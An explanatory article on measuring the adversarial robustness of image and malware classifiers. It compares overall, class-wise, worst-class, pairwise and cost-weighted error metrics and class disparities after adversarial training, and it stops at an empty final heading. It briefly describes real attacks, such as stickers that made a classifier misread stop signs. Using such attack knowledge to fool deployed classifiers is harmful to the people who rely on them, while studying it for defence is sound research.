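# Overall and Class-Specific Robustness of Classifiers: Which Misclassifications a Robustness Metric Should Count

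## Classifiers, adversarial inputs and pairs of classes

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes. It might label a file as malware or harmless, or a photograph as a cat, a truck or a frog. Adversarial robustness is a classifier's ability to keep giving the right label when someone makes small changes to the input to cause an error. Researchers usually report it as a single percentage averaged over all the test inputs, with every wrong label counted equally.

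Some misclassifications do much more damage than others. A malware detector that flags a harmless program wastes a user's time, while one that passes a malicious program lets an attacker in. Zhang and Evans (2018) start from this case in *Cost-Sensitive Robustness Against Adversarial Examples* and argue that, in security, only some errors are valuable to an attacker. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) argue that an attacker defeats the whole purpose of a malware detector if they can slightly edit a malicious file so that it is still malware but the detector labels it benign.

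A similar problem arises in medicine, even without an attacker. If a program labels a malignant skin lesion benign, the patient may go home untreated, while the opposite error usually leads to another check-up. Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing*, trained several classifiers on images of skin lesions. Two of them had nearly equal accuracy, 83.1% and 83.2%, but one found 0.8% of the malignant lesions and the other found 41.3%. Benign lesions were more common in the data, so a classifier could miss nearly every malignant one and lose little accuracy.

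### From scores to labels

Most classifiers in this literature are neural networks. The input is a list of numbers, which for an image are the brightness values of its pixels. Each layer of the network multiplies the numbers it receives by learned weights, adds constants, and applies a simple rule such as replacing negative values with zero. The last layer produces one score, called a logit, for each class, and the label is the class with the highest score. Many networks also apply a function called softmax, which turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to one, so that people can read them as probabilities. Softmax keeps the scores in the same order, so it doesn't change the label.

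Suppose a network gives an image of a handwritten 4 a score of 4.1 for class 4, 3.6 for class 9 and 0.5 for class 0. An attacker has to close a gap of 0.5 to make the network classify the image as a 9, and a gap of 3.6 to make it classify the image as a 0. The difficulty of each attack also depends on how fast the scores change as the pixels change.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that changes too small for a person to notice could alter a network's label for an image, and they named the altered images adversarial examples. The definition has since become more exact. Let x be an input with true class y, and let f_j(x) be its score for class j. An adversarial example is an input x′ that meets two conditions:

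‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε  and  argmax_j f_j(x′) ≠ y

The double bars stand for a norm, which measures the size of a change. Epsilon (ε) is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make, and "argmax" gives the class with the highest score.

This definition includes any input x that the network already mislabels, since a change of zero is then enough. This affects how one reads published figures. Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, tested a network they had trained on attacked images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. It labelled 84.22% of the test images correctly when they were unaltered and 49.43% under attack. Its overall robust error, the share of all test inputs that an attacker can push into any wrong class within the budget, was therefore 50.57%. The attack success rate was lower, at 41.31%, because it excludes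 images the network mislabelled before the attack.

Most work on images uses one of two norms. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single number in the input. A limit on it lets the attacker change every pixel value at once, each by up to the same amount. Brightness usually runs from 0 to 255, so a limit of 8/255 lets each value go up or down by as many as eight steps. The L2 norm is straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A limit on it applies to all the pixels together, so the attacker can change a few of them a lot or the whole image slightly.

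A robustness figure is of almost no use without its norm and budget, because an L2 budget has no equivalent L-infinity budget. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers (32 by 32 pixels in three colours). Changing all of them by 8/255 gives an L2 distance of about 1.74, roughly four times an L2 budget of 108/255. Yet that smaller L2 budget lets an attacker change a single number by 108/255, which is far more than an L-infinity budget of 8/255 allows. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, built a network to resist L2 changes and proved its labels correct on 42.5% of CIFAR-10 test images for every L2 change up to 108/255. Under an L-infinity attack with a budget of 8/255, only 21.0% of its labels were still correct.

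Zhang and Evans concede that neither norm measures exactly what people notice. Carlini and Wagner point out that each kind of data needs its own measure of distance. For malware, whether the edited file still does its harm matters more than the size of the edit.

### Where an attack starts and where it ends

The seed class is the true class of the input that an attacker starts from. The target class is the wrong class that the classifier assigns to the altered input. In a targeted attack, the attacker aims for one specific target class t, so the condition on the label becomes argmax_j f_j(x′) = t. In an untargeted attack, any wrong class counts as a success.

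Carlini and Wagner treat an untargeted attack as a shortcut for attacking every wrong class in turn and keeping the closest result. They also tested targeted attacks on undefended networks. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, their attack needed an average L2 change of 0.32 to reach the easiest wrong class, 0.96 to reach one picked at random, and 2.22 to reach the hardest. The spread was narrower on handwritten digits, with averages of 1.36 for the easiest class, 1.76 for a random one and 2.60 for the hardest.

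An untargeted attack looks for the easiest way to move an input out of its seed class, whether or not the resulting error is harmful. Misclassifying a truck as a car, for example, may be harmless. The main leaderboard of RobustBench, a public benchmark that covers more than 120 models, uses untargeted attacks on CIFAR-10 with an L-infinity budget of 8/255, so it ranks models by overall robustness.

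With two classes, targeted and untargeted attacks are the same, since each input has only one wrong class. A malware detector can make two kinds of error, and we can distinguish them by the seed class alone.

### Attacks and proofs

Empirical robustness is what testers observe against the attacks they tried, while certified robustness is what they can prove against every change within the budget, either with certainty or at a stated level of confidence.

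A failed attack does not prove that a classifier is robust, because the attack itself may be flawed. Defensive distillation, a training method from the mid-2010s, cut the success rate of the attacks then in use from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner wrote stronger attacks against distilled networks and found adversarial examples for every image they tried. In their measurements, distillation had raised the average total size of the network's scores from 5.8 to 482. The scores were so far apart that the computer rounded the gradients that several of the older attacks followed to zero, and those attacks stalled. The US standards agency NIST (2025) warns that many defences are still supported by failed attacks of this sort, and that new attacks may break them.

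To prove robustness, one finds, for each wrong class, the smallest value that the true class's score minus that class's score can take within the budget. If this minimum is above zero for every wrong class, no adversarial example exists. Finding the exact minimum usually takes too much computation, so most practical methods compute a guaranteed lower bound instead.

The networks of Lai and colleagues make the reasoning easy to follow. Their design puts a ceiling on how far the whole list of scores can move, in L2 distance, for each unit of change in the input. Call that ceiling L. If the list of scores moves by a distance d, the gap between any two of them shrinks by at most √2 times d. A correct label therefore survives every L2 change smaller than

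(top score − runner-up score) / (√2 × L)

With L equal to 1, a gap of 0.6 is just large enough for a perturbation budget of 108/255. Replacing the runner-up with another class gives a radius at least as large. Within that radius, no attacker can make the classifier predict that class, though they may still make it predict a different one.

Working with a safe underestimate has a price, which is that a proof can fail where no attack exists. Xin and colleagues use the phrase "sound but incomplete" for such methods: whatever they prove is true, but some true things escape them. Lai and colleagues ran a standard battery of attacks, AutoAttack, on a smaller version of their network, and so the size of the unsettled region is known for CIFAR-10:

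| L2 budget | Proved correct | Undecided | Wrong under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36/255 | 69.9% | 6.2% | 23.9% |
| 72/255 | 55.3% | 14.4% | 30.3% |
| 108/255 | 40.4% | 22.2% | 37.4% |

The last column includes the 18.9% of images that the network mislabels without any attack. At the largest budget, more than a fifth of the images have neither a proof of robustness nor a successful attack. A report could therefore correctly give this network's robustness as either 40.4%, the share proved robust, or 62.6%, the share that survived the attacks.

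Jung and Szyller explain that a single adversarial example inside the certified budget refutes a certificate, but not a measured rate of, say, 90% correct under attack, because that rate already allows for failures. They also planted mislabelled images in the training data of two networks with certified defences. For one of the networks, about 4.6% of the planted images they audited got a certified radius of zero. This is a weakness, but it violates no certificate, because those images had no guarantee.

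### The table of pairwise errors

The pairwise robust error for a given seed and target class is the share of inputs from the seed class that an attacker can push into the target class within the budget. These errors can be laid out in a table with a row for each seed class, a column for each target class, and an empty diagonal. The table has 90 cells for ten classes (10 × 9) and 999,000 for a thousand, which few people would try to fill completely. On ImageNet, Carlini and Wagner sampled 100 target classes to save time.

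Zhang and Evans made the full table for a network they had trained for overall robustness on handwritten digits, with an L-infinity budget of 0.2, a fifth of the brightness range. They could not certify 13.80% of the test images. The cells of the table differed by a factor of almost forty. Only 0.26% of the 1s (three images) lacked a proof against being misclassified as a 9, while about 10% of the 9s lacked one against being misclassified as a 4. Pairs of digits that look alike tended to have higher rates.

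These cells count failed proofs, so they are upper limits on the true pairwise errors. It is hard to tell from the table alone how loose these limits are. For a network with no robustness training, all 90 cells were at 100%, but it is doubtful that real attacks would succeed that often. On their own undefended digit network, Carlini and Wagner needed an average L-infinity change of 0.23 to reach the hardest target, which is more than the budget here. The 100% cells also show that a row need not add up to 100%, because a single image can be open to attack towards several targets.

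Researchers have studied pairwise errors mostly on a few image datasets. MNIST has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images of digits, in ten classes. CIFAR-10 also has ten classes, six of animals and four of vehicles, with 1,000 test images in each. ImageNet is larger, with a thousand classes. HAM10k contains images of pigmented skin lesions, which Xin and colleagues sort into benign and malignant, so only two misclassifications are possible. They treat labelling a malignant lesion benign as ten times as bad as the reverse.

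Zhang and Evans say that the digits and the small photographs are toy data sets with no natural costs, so they had to make some up. One of their examples is cheque forgery, where it matters whether a 1 turns into a 9 or a 9 into a 1, and the payer and the payee would disagree about which is worse. Anyone who fills in a cost matrix, a table that gives the harm of each seed-to-target error, has to decide which of the 90 cells should count and how much.

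## How a table of pairwise errors becomes one number

Full tables of pairwise errors are awkward to compare, so researchers usually reduce each classifier's table to a single number. They can do this in several ways, and the choice can change which classifier looks safer.

Luo, Li and colleagues point out in *On Configurable Defense against Adversarial Example Attacks* (2018) that a car mistaking a yield sign for a stop sign causes no problem, while the opposite mistake may cause a severe accident. *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017) describes how black and white stickers on a real stop sign made a research classifier give it the attackers' chosen label in 84.8% of the video frames filmed from a moving car. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) reports much lower overall success rates against commercial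 systems, although some attacks worked every time on certain functions of those systems.

Suppose a test set has 100 images each of stop signs, yield signs and speed-limit signs, and someone has worked out exactly how many of them an attacker can push into each wrong class within the budget. Here are some made-up results for two classifiers:

| Seed class → target class | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
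| Stop → speed limit | 20 | 2 |
| Stop → yield | 10 (all among those 20) | 30 (including those 2) |
| Yield → speed limit | 10 | 20 |
| Speed limit → stop | 10 | 20 |
| Yield → stop | 0 | 0 |
| Speed limit → yield | 0 | 0 |

Suppose also that the error in the top row is the dangerous one, because a car that mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign may not stop.

### From pairs to classes

For an input x, let R(x) be the set of wrong classes that an attacker can push it into within the budget. The set is empty if the attacker can't push x anywhere. If the classifier mislabels x without any attack, that wrong label is already in R(x). With N_j test inputs in seed class j, and N inputs in total, the main error rates are:

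- Pairwise robust error: P_jk = (inputs of class j with k in R(x)) / N_j
- Class-wise robust error: E_j = (inputs of class j with R(x) not empty) / N_j
- Worst-class robust error: the largest E_j
- Overall robust error: Σ_j (N_j / N) × E_j

When researchers work with proofs, R(x) holds every class that they can't rule out.

The attacker can make model A misclassify 20 of the stop signs, 10 of the yield signs and 10 of the speed-limit signs. The total is 40 out of 300 images, an overall robust error of 13.3%. The counts for model B are 30, 20 and 20, which gives 70 out of 300, or 23.3%. Stop signs are the worst class for both models, with an error of 20% for A and 30% for B. So A looks better both overall and in its worst class.

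A has the lower error in all three seed classes, so it would still look better if stop signs had ten or a hundred times the weight of the others. But an attacker who wants a car to drive past a stop sign can succeed with 20 of the images against A and only two against B. No weighting of the seed classes can show this difference, because it depends on which classes the classifiers mistake stop signs for.

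### Why the pairs do not add up

Model A's pairwise counts add up to 50, but only 40 of its images are open to attack. The attacker can push ten of the stop signs into either wrong class, so those ten appear in two cells of the table. Overall robust error counts the union of the cells, meaning that an image counts once however many targets it can reach. For any seed class, this puts the class-wise error between two limits:

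largest P_jk in the row ≤ E_j ≤ sum of the P_jk in the row

A reader with only A's six pairwise counts could work out that its error on stop signs is between 20% and 30%, but not the exact rate. The same is true of published tables, unless the researchers also report the class-wise errors.

Error counts add up across seed classes because each input has only one true class. Zhang and Evans report that they could not certify 14.45% of 5,074 odd digits (733 images) and 13.13% of 4,926 even digits (647 images). The total is 1,380 images, which gives the overall figure of 13.80%. Error counts split by target class would not add up this way.

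In some tables, the cells of a class do add up. In *Enhancing Robust Fairness via Confusional Spectral Regularization*, Jin, Wu and colleagues (2025) attack each input once, using the allowed change that most increases the network's loss, the quantity minimized in training. They then count the altered inputs by true class and assigned label in a table called a confusion matrix. Each altered input has exactly one label, so a seed class's cells for wrong labels sum to its error. The largest of these sums is the worst-class robust error.

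This is convenient for studying whole classes, but it can hide a dangerous pair. The confusion matrix records where one attack sent each image and omits the other classes the attacker could have reached, which the pairwise table includes. If the attack happened to send A's ten doubly exposed stop signs to yield, the stop → speed limit cell would show 10 images instead of 20. In B's table, it could show none instead of two.

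Luo and colleagues define a pair's robustness slightly differently, as the share of images that the classifier still labels i after a targeted attack from class i towards class j. An image that the classifier assigns to a third class therefore also counts as a failure. They combine the pairs either in a weighted sum or by taking the least robust pair. In the traffic-sign example, the highest pairwise error is 20% for A (stop → speed limit) and 30% for B (stop → yield). This again favours A, because this measure leaves out harm and A's weakest pair is also the most harmful one.

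Carlini and Wagner's three choices of target (the easiest, a random one and the hardest) also give three ways to reduce a row of the table to an error rate. Choosing the easiest target gives the overall robust error. Choosing a target at random succeeds in 50 of the 600 image-target pairs for A (8.3%) and 72 of 600 for B (12%). Choosing the hardest succeeds only if the attacker can reach every wrong class, which is true of ten images for A (3.3%) and two for B (0.7%). B has the lower error rate under this last choice, but the rate doesn't take into account that speed limits are more dangerous, so it would be the same if the harmful error were stop → yield.

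### Putting a cost on each error

To make the harm count, one needs a cost matrix, whose entry C_jk is the cost of an input of class j getting the label k. Zhang and Evans start with matrices of zeros and ones, which simply mark the errors that matter. They define the cost-sensitive robust error as

(inputs that an attacker can push into at least one target with a non-zero cost) / (inputs from seed classes with some non-zero cost)

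If the metric counts only stop signs misclassified as speed limit signs, the denominator is the 100 stop signs, and the error is 20% for A and 2% for B.

Counting more kinds of error can lower a model's error rate, because it can also add images to the denominator. Suppose the developer decides that yield → speed limit matters too. The attacker now has 30 useful images against A and 22 against B, but the yield signs raise the denominator to 200. A's error therefore drops from 20% to 15%, even though more of its failures count than before, while B's rises from 2% to 11%. The same effect makes some of Zhang and Evans's results hard to compare. For the network they had trained for overall robustness, the error was 10.08% (99 of 982 images) when only 4 → 9 mattered and 2.23% (198 of 8,865) when any digit turning into a 1 mattered, so the lower percentage covers twice as many images. Percentages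 for two models are comparable if the cost matrix and the test set are the same, but percentages for two cost matrices may not be.

Zeros and ones can't express that one error is five times as bad as another. For this, Zhang and Evans define the robust cost. They add up the costs of all the targets that each input can reach, then average over the inputs from seed classes with some non-zero cost. In terms of the pairwise errors,

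robust cost = Σ_j N_j × (Σ_k C_jk × P_jk) / Σ_j N_j

where j runs only over those seed classes. Now let stop → speed limit cost c, and let every other error cost 1. All three seed classes have some cost, so the denominator is 300:

Model A: (20c + 10 + 10 + 10) / 300 = (20c + 30) / 300

Model B: (2c + 30 + 20 + 20) / 300 = (2c + 70) / 300

B has the lower robust cost when

20c + 30 > 2c + 70

18c > 40

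c > 2.22

B makes 18 fewer dangerous errors and 40 more ordinary ones. It is the better model if one dangerous error does more harm than about 2.2 ordinary ones (40/18).

A robust cost computed from proofs also depends on which targets count as reachable. Zhang and Evans count a target as reachable if they can't prove that the true class's score stays above the target's, even if a third class would score highest and become the label. Xin and colleagues compare the target with the highest-scoring class, but they assign a certified radius of zero to every image that the classifier mislabels without an attack, so each of these images adds the cost of every target in its row. If c is 10, a stop sign that the classifier already labels a yield sign would add 11 to the total, even if no change within the budget could make the classifier label it a speed limit sign.

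### When one success is enough

Adding up the targets is a little odd as a description of an attack. A stop sign with stickers on it gets one label at a time, and if the attacker can make it read as a speed limit, the fact that they could also have made it read as a yield sign does no further harm. An attacker who knows the costs and needs one success will go for the costliest target they can reach. The matching formula replaces the sum for each input with a maximum:

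costliest-target cost = Σ_x (largest C_jk with k in R(x)) / Σ_j N_j

Here j is the true class of x, and an input with an empty R(x) adds nothing. This agrees with the general definition of adversarial risk in *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019), the average of the highest loss that any allowed change can cause. If the loss is the entry in the cost matrix, the highest loss is the highest cost among the reachable targets. If every error costs 1, the formula gives the overall robust error, 40/300 for A and 70/300 for B. With the same costs, the summed robust cost is 50/300 for A and 72/300 for B, so it does not reduce to the overall robust error.

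For c of at least 1, the ten doubly exposed stop signs now add c each to A's total instead of c + 1, and the two in B's total do the same:

Model A: (20c + 10 + 10) / 300 = (20c + 20) / 300

Model B: (2c + 28 + 20 + 20) / 300 = (2c + 68) / 300

B has the lower cost when

20c + 20 > 2c + 68

18c > 48

c > 2.67

The two rules rank A and B differently when c is between 2.22 and 2.67. At 2.5, for example, the summed cost is 0.267 for A and 0.250 for B, while the costliest-target cost is 0.233 for A and 0.243 for B. The range is narrow because few images in the example can reach more than one target. With ten or a thousand classes, an image can reach many more, and the choice of rule may matter more. With two classes, each input has only one wrong label, so the rules always give the same result.

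Xin and colleagues' results suggest that such disagreements occur in practice. In one CIFAR-10 test, every error from a single seed class had the same cost. They compared a network trained on images with random noise added to one trained to have larger certified radii. The second network certified a larger share of images against every costly target (27.3% versus 22.3%), but it also had a higher summed cost (5.27 versus 4.99). Its vulnerable images were open to more targets on average. I would not rely too heavily on these figures, though.

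In the same set of results, one network has 49.6% of its images uncertified at a summed cost of 0.18, and another has 42.0% uncertified at a summed cost of 0.39. The network with more uncertified images has the lower cost, although the two measures should rise and fall together when only one pair of classes has a cost.

The costliest-target rule suits a security problem in which the attacker's gain is the owner's loss. The sum makes more sense if several attackers want different things, or if nobody knows which target an attacker will choose. Dividing the sum by the number of wrong classes gives the average cost of an attack with a randomly chosen target. The sum also needs only the pairwise table, while the costliest-target rule requires a record of which targets each image can reach.

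Multiplying the costs by the counts from an untargeted attack gives another answer. If that attack causes every doubly exposed stop sign to be classified as yield, A's total is 10c + 30 and B's is 70, so B's total is lower only when c is above 4. This calculation underestimates the harm a deliberate attacker could do.

A cost such as 0.77 is hard to interpret without a baseline. Ferrer (2022), in *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics*, proposes dividing a classifier's expected cost by that of the best system that ignores its input and always gives the same answer. This baseline also works under attack, because an attacker can't change a fixed answer. In the traffic-sign example, a system that always answers "stop" gets 200 of the 300 images wrong at a cost of 1 each, for an average cost of 0.67. With c at 10, the summed cost under attack is 0.77 for A, which is worse than always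 answering "stop", and 0.30 for B, which is better.

### The weights behind each number

Every one of these measures gives some weight to each seed class and each target, even if nobody chose the weights on purpose:

| Measure | Weight of each seed class | Weight of each target class |
|---|---|---|
| Overall robust error | Its share of the test set | Equal, and an input counts once |
| Average of the class-wise errors | Equal | Equal, and an input counts once |
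| Worst-class robust error | All on the worst class | Equal, and an input counts once |
| Highest pairwise error | All on the seed class of one pair | All on the target class of that pair |
| Cost-sensitive robust error | Its share of the inputs from seed classes with a cost | Equal if the error has a cost, otherwise zero |
| Robust cost | Its share of the inputs from seed classes with a cost | Its cost, added for every reachable target |
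| Costliest-target cost | Its share of the inputs from seed classes with a cost | Its cost, for the costliest reachable target only |

An average over all test images weights each class by its share of the test set, which is easy to overlook. *Robust Classification using Robust Feature Augmentation* (2019) reports that LISA, a collection of US traffic signs, has 1,821 images of stop signs and two of 55 mph speed-limit signs. In an average over all those images, stop signs would have about 900 times the weight of 55 mph signs.

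Such shares often depend on how people collected the data. In *Man vs. Computer*, Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues (2012) built a benchmark of German traffic signs from about ten hours of video filmed from a car. Cars pass stop signs, yield signs and low speed limits slowly, so the camera captured more images of them. To correct for this, the researchers kept 30 images of each physical sign. They also dropped any class with fewer than nine usable signs. The remaining 43 classes still differ in frequency, and the test set keeps the same proportions. These choices are sensible for a benchmark but unrelated to how much harm an error does.

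Ferrer shows that ordinary error rates are special cases of expected cost, which multiplies the frequency of each true class by the rate and cost of each error, then sums the results. The usual error rate sets every cost to 1. Averaging the class-wise errors amounts to making the cost of an error inversely proportional to the frequency of its true class, so an error on a class half as common has twice the cost. Few people who report that average would say they believe errors on rarer classes are more harmful in that proportion.

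Worst-class error can be interpreted similarly. Zhang, Menon and colleagues (2020), in *Coping with Label Shift via Distributionally Robust Optimisation*, consider an adversary who chooses how common each class will be after training. If any mix is allowed, the worst one contains only the class with the highest loss. They say this may be too pessimistic and describe a milder rule that caps each class's weight at 1/k, which gives the average loss of the k worst classes. With k at 2, the robust error would be 15% for A and 25% for B. *Distributionally Robust Post-hoc Classifiers under Prior Shifts* (2023) instead limits how far the mix may move from a chosen starting point. If the classes start with equal weights, a limit of zero gives the average accuracy, and a very loose limit gives the accuracy of the worst class. All of these rules rank A above B, because they change only the weights of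 the seed classes.

Once the targets have different costs, the mix of seed classes can decide which model wins. Let p be the share of stop signs in the test set, and keep the pairwise error rates as they are. Under the summed cost, B is better when

p × (0.20c + 0.10) + (1 − p) × 0.10 > p × (0.02c + 0.30) + (1 − p) × 0.20

which simplifies to

c > (0.20 + 0.10 × (1 − p) / p) / 0.18

Under the costliest-target rule, 0.28 takes the place of the 0.20 at the start of the bracket. The break-even costs are then:

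| Share of stop signs | Summed cost | Costliest target |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| 1 in 3 | 2.2 | 2.7 |
| 1 in 10 | 6.1 | 6.6 |
| 1 in 43 | 24.4 | 24.9 |

The bottom row shows the result if stop signs were one of 43 equally common classes and the error rates on the other classes stayed at 10% for A and 20% for B. A developer who considered the dangerous error ten times as bad as the rest would choose B on the original test set and A on this one, though neither model has changed. Ferrer proposes measuring the error rates on the available test data, then replacing the test set's class frequencies with those expected in use. A car maker would need to estimate how often its cars encounter stop signs and, if attackers prefer stop signs, what share of altered signs are stop signs.

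## How unevenly robustness is spread, and what it costs to raise the worst class

Classifiers are usually more robust on some classes than on others, which makes the weight a metric gives to each seed class matter more. On CIFAR-10, an attacker can fool a typical robust classifier on far more cat images than car images, even though the training data contains the same number of each.

### What adversarial training does to each class

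Most of the evidence comes from adversarial training, the most common way to make a network robust. In ordinary training, a program shows the network batches of labelled images and adjusts its weights to lower the loss. Adversarial training puts an attack in front of each adjustment. The program first alters every image in the batch to make the loss as high as it can within the budget, then adjusts the weights so that the network does better on the altered images. In symbols, it looks for the network f that minimizes

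average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(f(x + δ), y) ]

where δ is the change to the image. Finding the exact maximum takes too long, so most people use projected gradient descent (PGD). It takes several small steps in the direction that raises the loss, and after each step it trims the total change back to the budget. A popular variant called TRADES splits the loss into two parts. One rewards correct labels on unaltered images, and the other rewards similar outputs for the altered and unaltered versions of an image.

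Both methods minimize an average over all the training images, so nothing in them stops a network from doing well on some classes and badly on others. Two groups drew attention to this at about the same time: Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness*, and Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *To be Robust or to be Fair*, who first posted their results in 2020. The second group trained the same kind of network on CIFAR-10 with and without PGD attacks, at an L-infinity budget of 8/255. Clean error here means the error on unaltered images:

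| Class | Clean error, ordinary training | Clean error, adversarial training | Robust error, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 11.3% | 34.8% | 82.7% |
| Deer | 6.1% | 20.8% | 74.7% |
| Bird | 6.4% | 23.3% | 68.4% |
| Dog | 10.0% | 26.9% | 66.4% |
| Frog | 5.1% | 12.6% | 51.5% |
| Horse | 5.2% | 9.8% | 47.0% |
| Plane | 4.0% | 11.7% | 44.9% |
| Truck | 4.3% | 9.5% | 42.3% |
| Ship | 3.5% | 6.4% | 40.8% |
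| Car | 1.8% | 6.1% | 34.3% |

After ordinary training, the attack always worked, so the robust error was 100% in every class. Adversarial training lowered the robust error by 65.7 points for cars and 17.3 for cats. It also raised the clean error of every class, by 4.3 points for cars and 23.5 for cats. All six animal classes ended up with a higher robust error than any of the four vehicle classes.

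Xu and colleagues call the differences between classes negligible in the ordinary network. That slightly understates them, since the network's clean error was already six times as high for cats as for cars. Adversarial training made the clean errors for these two classes more unequal in absolute terms, tripling the gap from 9.5 to 28.7 percentage points, but slightly less unequal in relative terms, lowering the ratio from 6.3 to 5.7.

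Xu and colleagues found the same pattern in a larger network, under L2 attacks, with a certified defence, and on photographs of house numbers, where the robust error ranged from 38.8% for the digit 1 to 73.7% for the digit 8. Benz and colleagues measured how far each class's accuracy lay from the average, which gave them a profile for each network design. On CIFAR-10, every pair of designs had profiles with a cosine similarity above 0.93, where 1 means the same shape. Changing the training algorithm or its settings made even less difference. This suggests that the images are the main reason some classes are weak.

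### Why the hard classes gain least

Benz and colleagues attribute a class's weakness to its close resemblance to another class. Cats and dogs look alike, and the researchers' network mistook cats for dogs about as often as dogs for cats. CIFAR-100, a related dataset, has 100 classes in 20 groups, such as people and reptiles. The network often mistook one kind of person for another but almost never mistook a person for a reptile.

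This explains which classes are weak, but not why adversarial training should widen the gap. To explain that, Xu and colleagues built a simple mathematical model with two equally common classes. The easy class clusters tightly around one point, and the hard class spreads more widely around another. They showed that the best linear classifier gives every feature the same weight, so only the cut-off between the classes is left to choose.

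With a single feature, the model is simple enough to work through by hand. Suppose the easy class is centred at −2 with a standard deviation of 1, and the hard class is centred at 2 with a standard deviation of 2. The classifier assigns every number above a cut-off to the hard class. Xu and colleagues' formula gives −0.34 as the cut-off with the lowest average clean error.

Now give the attacker a budget of 1. They can move every input one unit towards the other class, so a classifier under attack faces two classes with centres at −1 and 1. The best cut-off for these is 0.24. The error rates at the two cut-offs are:

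| | Cut-off −0.34 (ordinary) | Cut-off 0.24 (robust) |
|---|---|---|
| Easy class, clean | 4.8% | 1.3% |
| Hard class, clean | 12.1% | 18.9% |
| Easy class, under attack | 25.5% | 10.8% |
| Hard class, under attack | 25.1% | 35.2% |
| Average, under attack | 25.3% | 23.0% |

The cut-off moves towards the hard class because the easy class is more compact. Once the attack has pushed the two classes together, a small shift corrects many errors on easy inputs and adds fewer on the hard ones, which are more spread out. The two classes were almost equally robust with the ordinary cut-off. The shift raises robust accuracy by nearly 15 points on the easy class and lowers it by 10 on the hard class, so the average robust error falls by 2.3 points.

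The model predicts that the easy class's clean error will fall, but in real networks trained on CIFAR-10, clean error rose in all ten classes. Xu and colleagues dealt with this by adding many weak features to the model, each so small that the attacker can reverse it. An ordinary classifier benefits from these features but a robust one has to ignore them, so clean error rises in both classes, and more in the hard one. Their theorems are about clean errors, and the evidence on robust errors comes mostly from the experiments. In the model, a "hard" class is one that is widely spread, whereas Benz and colleagues use the word for a class that is close to another, and the cat class may well be both.

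### Are more robust models more unequal?

Shah, Visavadiya and Padala (2026), in *GF-Score*, scored 22 published models class by class, 17 of them for CIFAR-10 and five for ImageNet. Their score for an image x with true class y is

g(x) = √(π/2) × max{p_y − (highest p_j of any wrong class), 0}

where the p's are the network's outputs, converted to numbers between 0 and 1. The score of a class is the average of g over its images. It lies between 0 and about 1.25, and nobody has to run an attack to compute it.

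Shah and colleagues describe g as a certified lower bound on the L2 change needed to alter the label. This seems doubtful for single images, because dividing all of a network's raw scores by the same constant changes g but not the labels or the distance to the nearest adversarial example. With softmax outputs and a small enough constant, every correctly labelled image would score close to 1.25, however easy it was to attack. It seems safer to treat g as a measure of confidence that tends to go along with robustness. Shah and colleagues tune such a constant, which on CIFAR-10 raised the rank correlation between their scores and RobustBench's attack results from 0.66 to 0.87 (1 would mean the same order).

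Cats had the lowest score in 13 of the 17 CIFAR-10 models, and dogs in the other four. Two of the ImageNet models had a worst-class score of 0.000. Because g is zero whenever the network mislabels the unaltered image, a class average of 0.000 means that the network got almost none of the images right even before an attack. With a thousand classes, the lowest score also depends partly on which test images happened to be chosen.

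Shah and colleagues conclude that more robust models are more unequal. They base this on the range, the highest class score minus the lowest. Their own tables give a different answer if one uses the Gini coefficient, a measure best known from statistics on income. It is half the average difference between two classes' scores, divided by the mean score, so it measures inequality relative to the overall level. The rank correlations for the 17 CIFAR-10 models, calculated from the published table, are:

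| Measure of overall robustness | With the range | With the Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Average GF-Score | +0.90 | −0.81 |
| RobustBench accuracy under attack | +0.60 | −0.67 |

More robust models have larger gaps between classes in absolute terms but smaller ones in relative terms. The model with the smallest range, which Shah and colleagues call the fairest, scores 0.047 for its weakest class, dogs, and 0.158 for its strongest classes, more than three times as much. The model with the highest average scores 0.335 for its weakest class, cats, and 0.654 for its strongest, cars, which is less than twice as much. Its range is almost three times as large as the first model's, but its weakest class scores twice as high as the first model's strongest.

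A model whose scores are all close to zero can't have a large range, so some of the +0.90 correlation follows from arithmetic alone. The average score also has a rank correlation of +0.93 with the worst-class score. In this group of models, those with better overall robustness mostly had a more robust worst class too, and a developer who picked a model for its small range could end up with less robustness in every class.

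### Training for the worst class

If it is known how much harm each error does, training can target the most harmful ones. Otherwise, it can aim to make the robust error of the worst class as low as possible. This limits the average error for any mix of seed classes, since that average can't exceed the worst class's error. But the effort then goes to the hardest class, which may not be one that anyone worries about, such as the harmless files in a malware detector.

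The obvious approach is to give weak classes more weight in the loss. After every pass through the data, Benz and colleagues added 0.05 to the weight of each class whose accuracy was below average and subtracted 0.05 from the weight of each class above it. This cut the gap between the average robust accuracy and that of the worst class, cats, from more than 30 points to about 15. But cats gained only about 7 points, while the average fell from 48.8% to 40.2%, so more than half of the narrowing came from the other classes getting worse.

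Xu and colleagues proposed a more elaborate method, fair robust learning (FRL). It splits each class's robust error into clean error and boundary error, which is the share of images that the network labels correctly until someone attacks them. The developer limits how far either error may exceed the average in any class, for example to 5 points. When a class breaks the limit, FRL gives that error more weight or trains the class with a larger perturbation budget. Changing the weights alone was not enough: when the boundary error of deer was given more weight, it fell, but the clean error of deer rose.

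Using both tools lowered the worst-class robust error from 82.7% to 69.5% and the average robust error from 56.4% to 52.7%, while the average clean error rose from 15.5% to 17.0%. TRADES at a strong setting had a lower average robust error, 49.3%, but a higher worst-class robust error, 77.6%. The 5-point limits didn't hold on the test images, where the worst class was 9.8 points above the average in clean error and 8.8 in boundary error.

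### WAT, step by step

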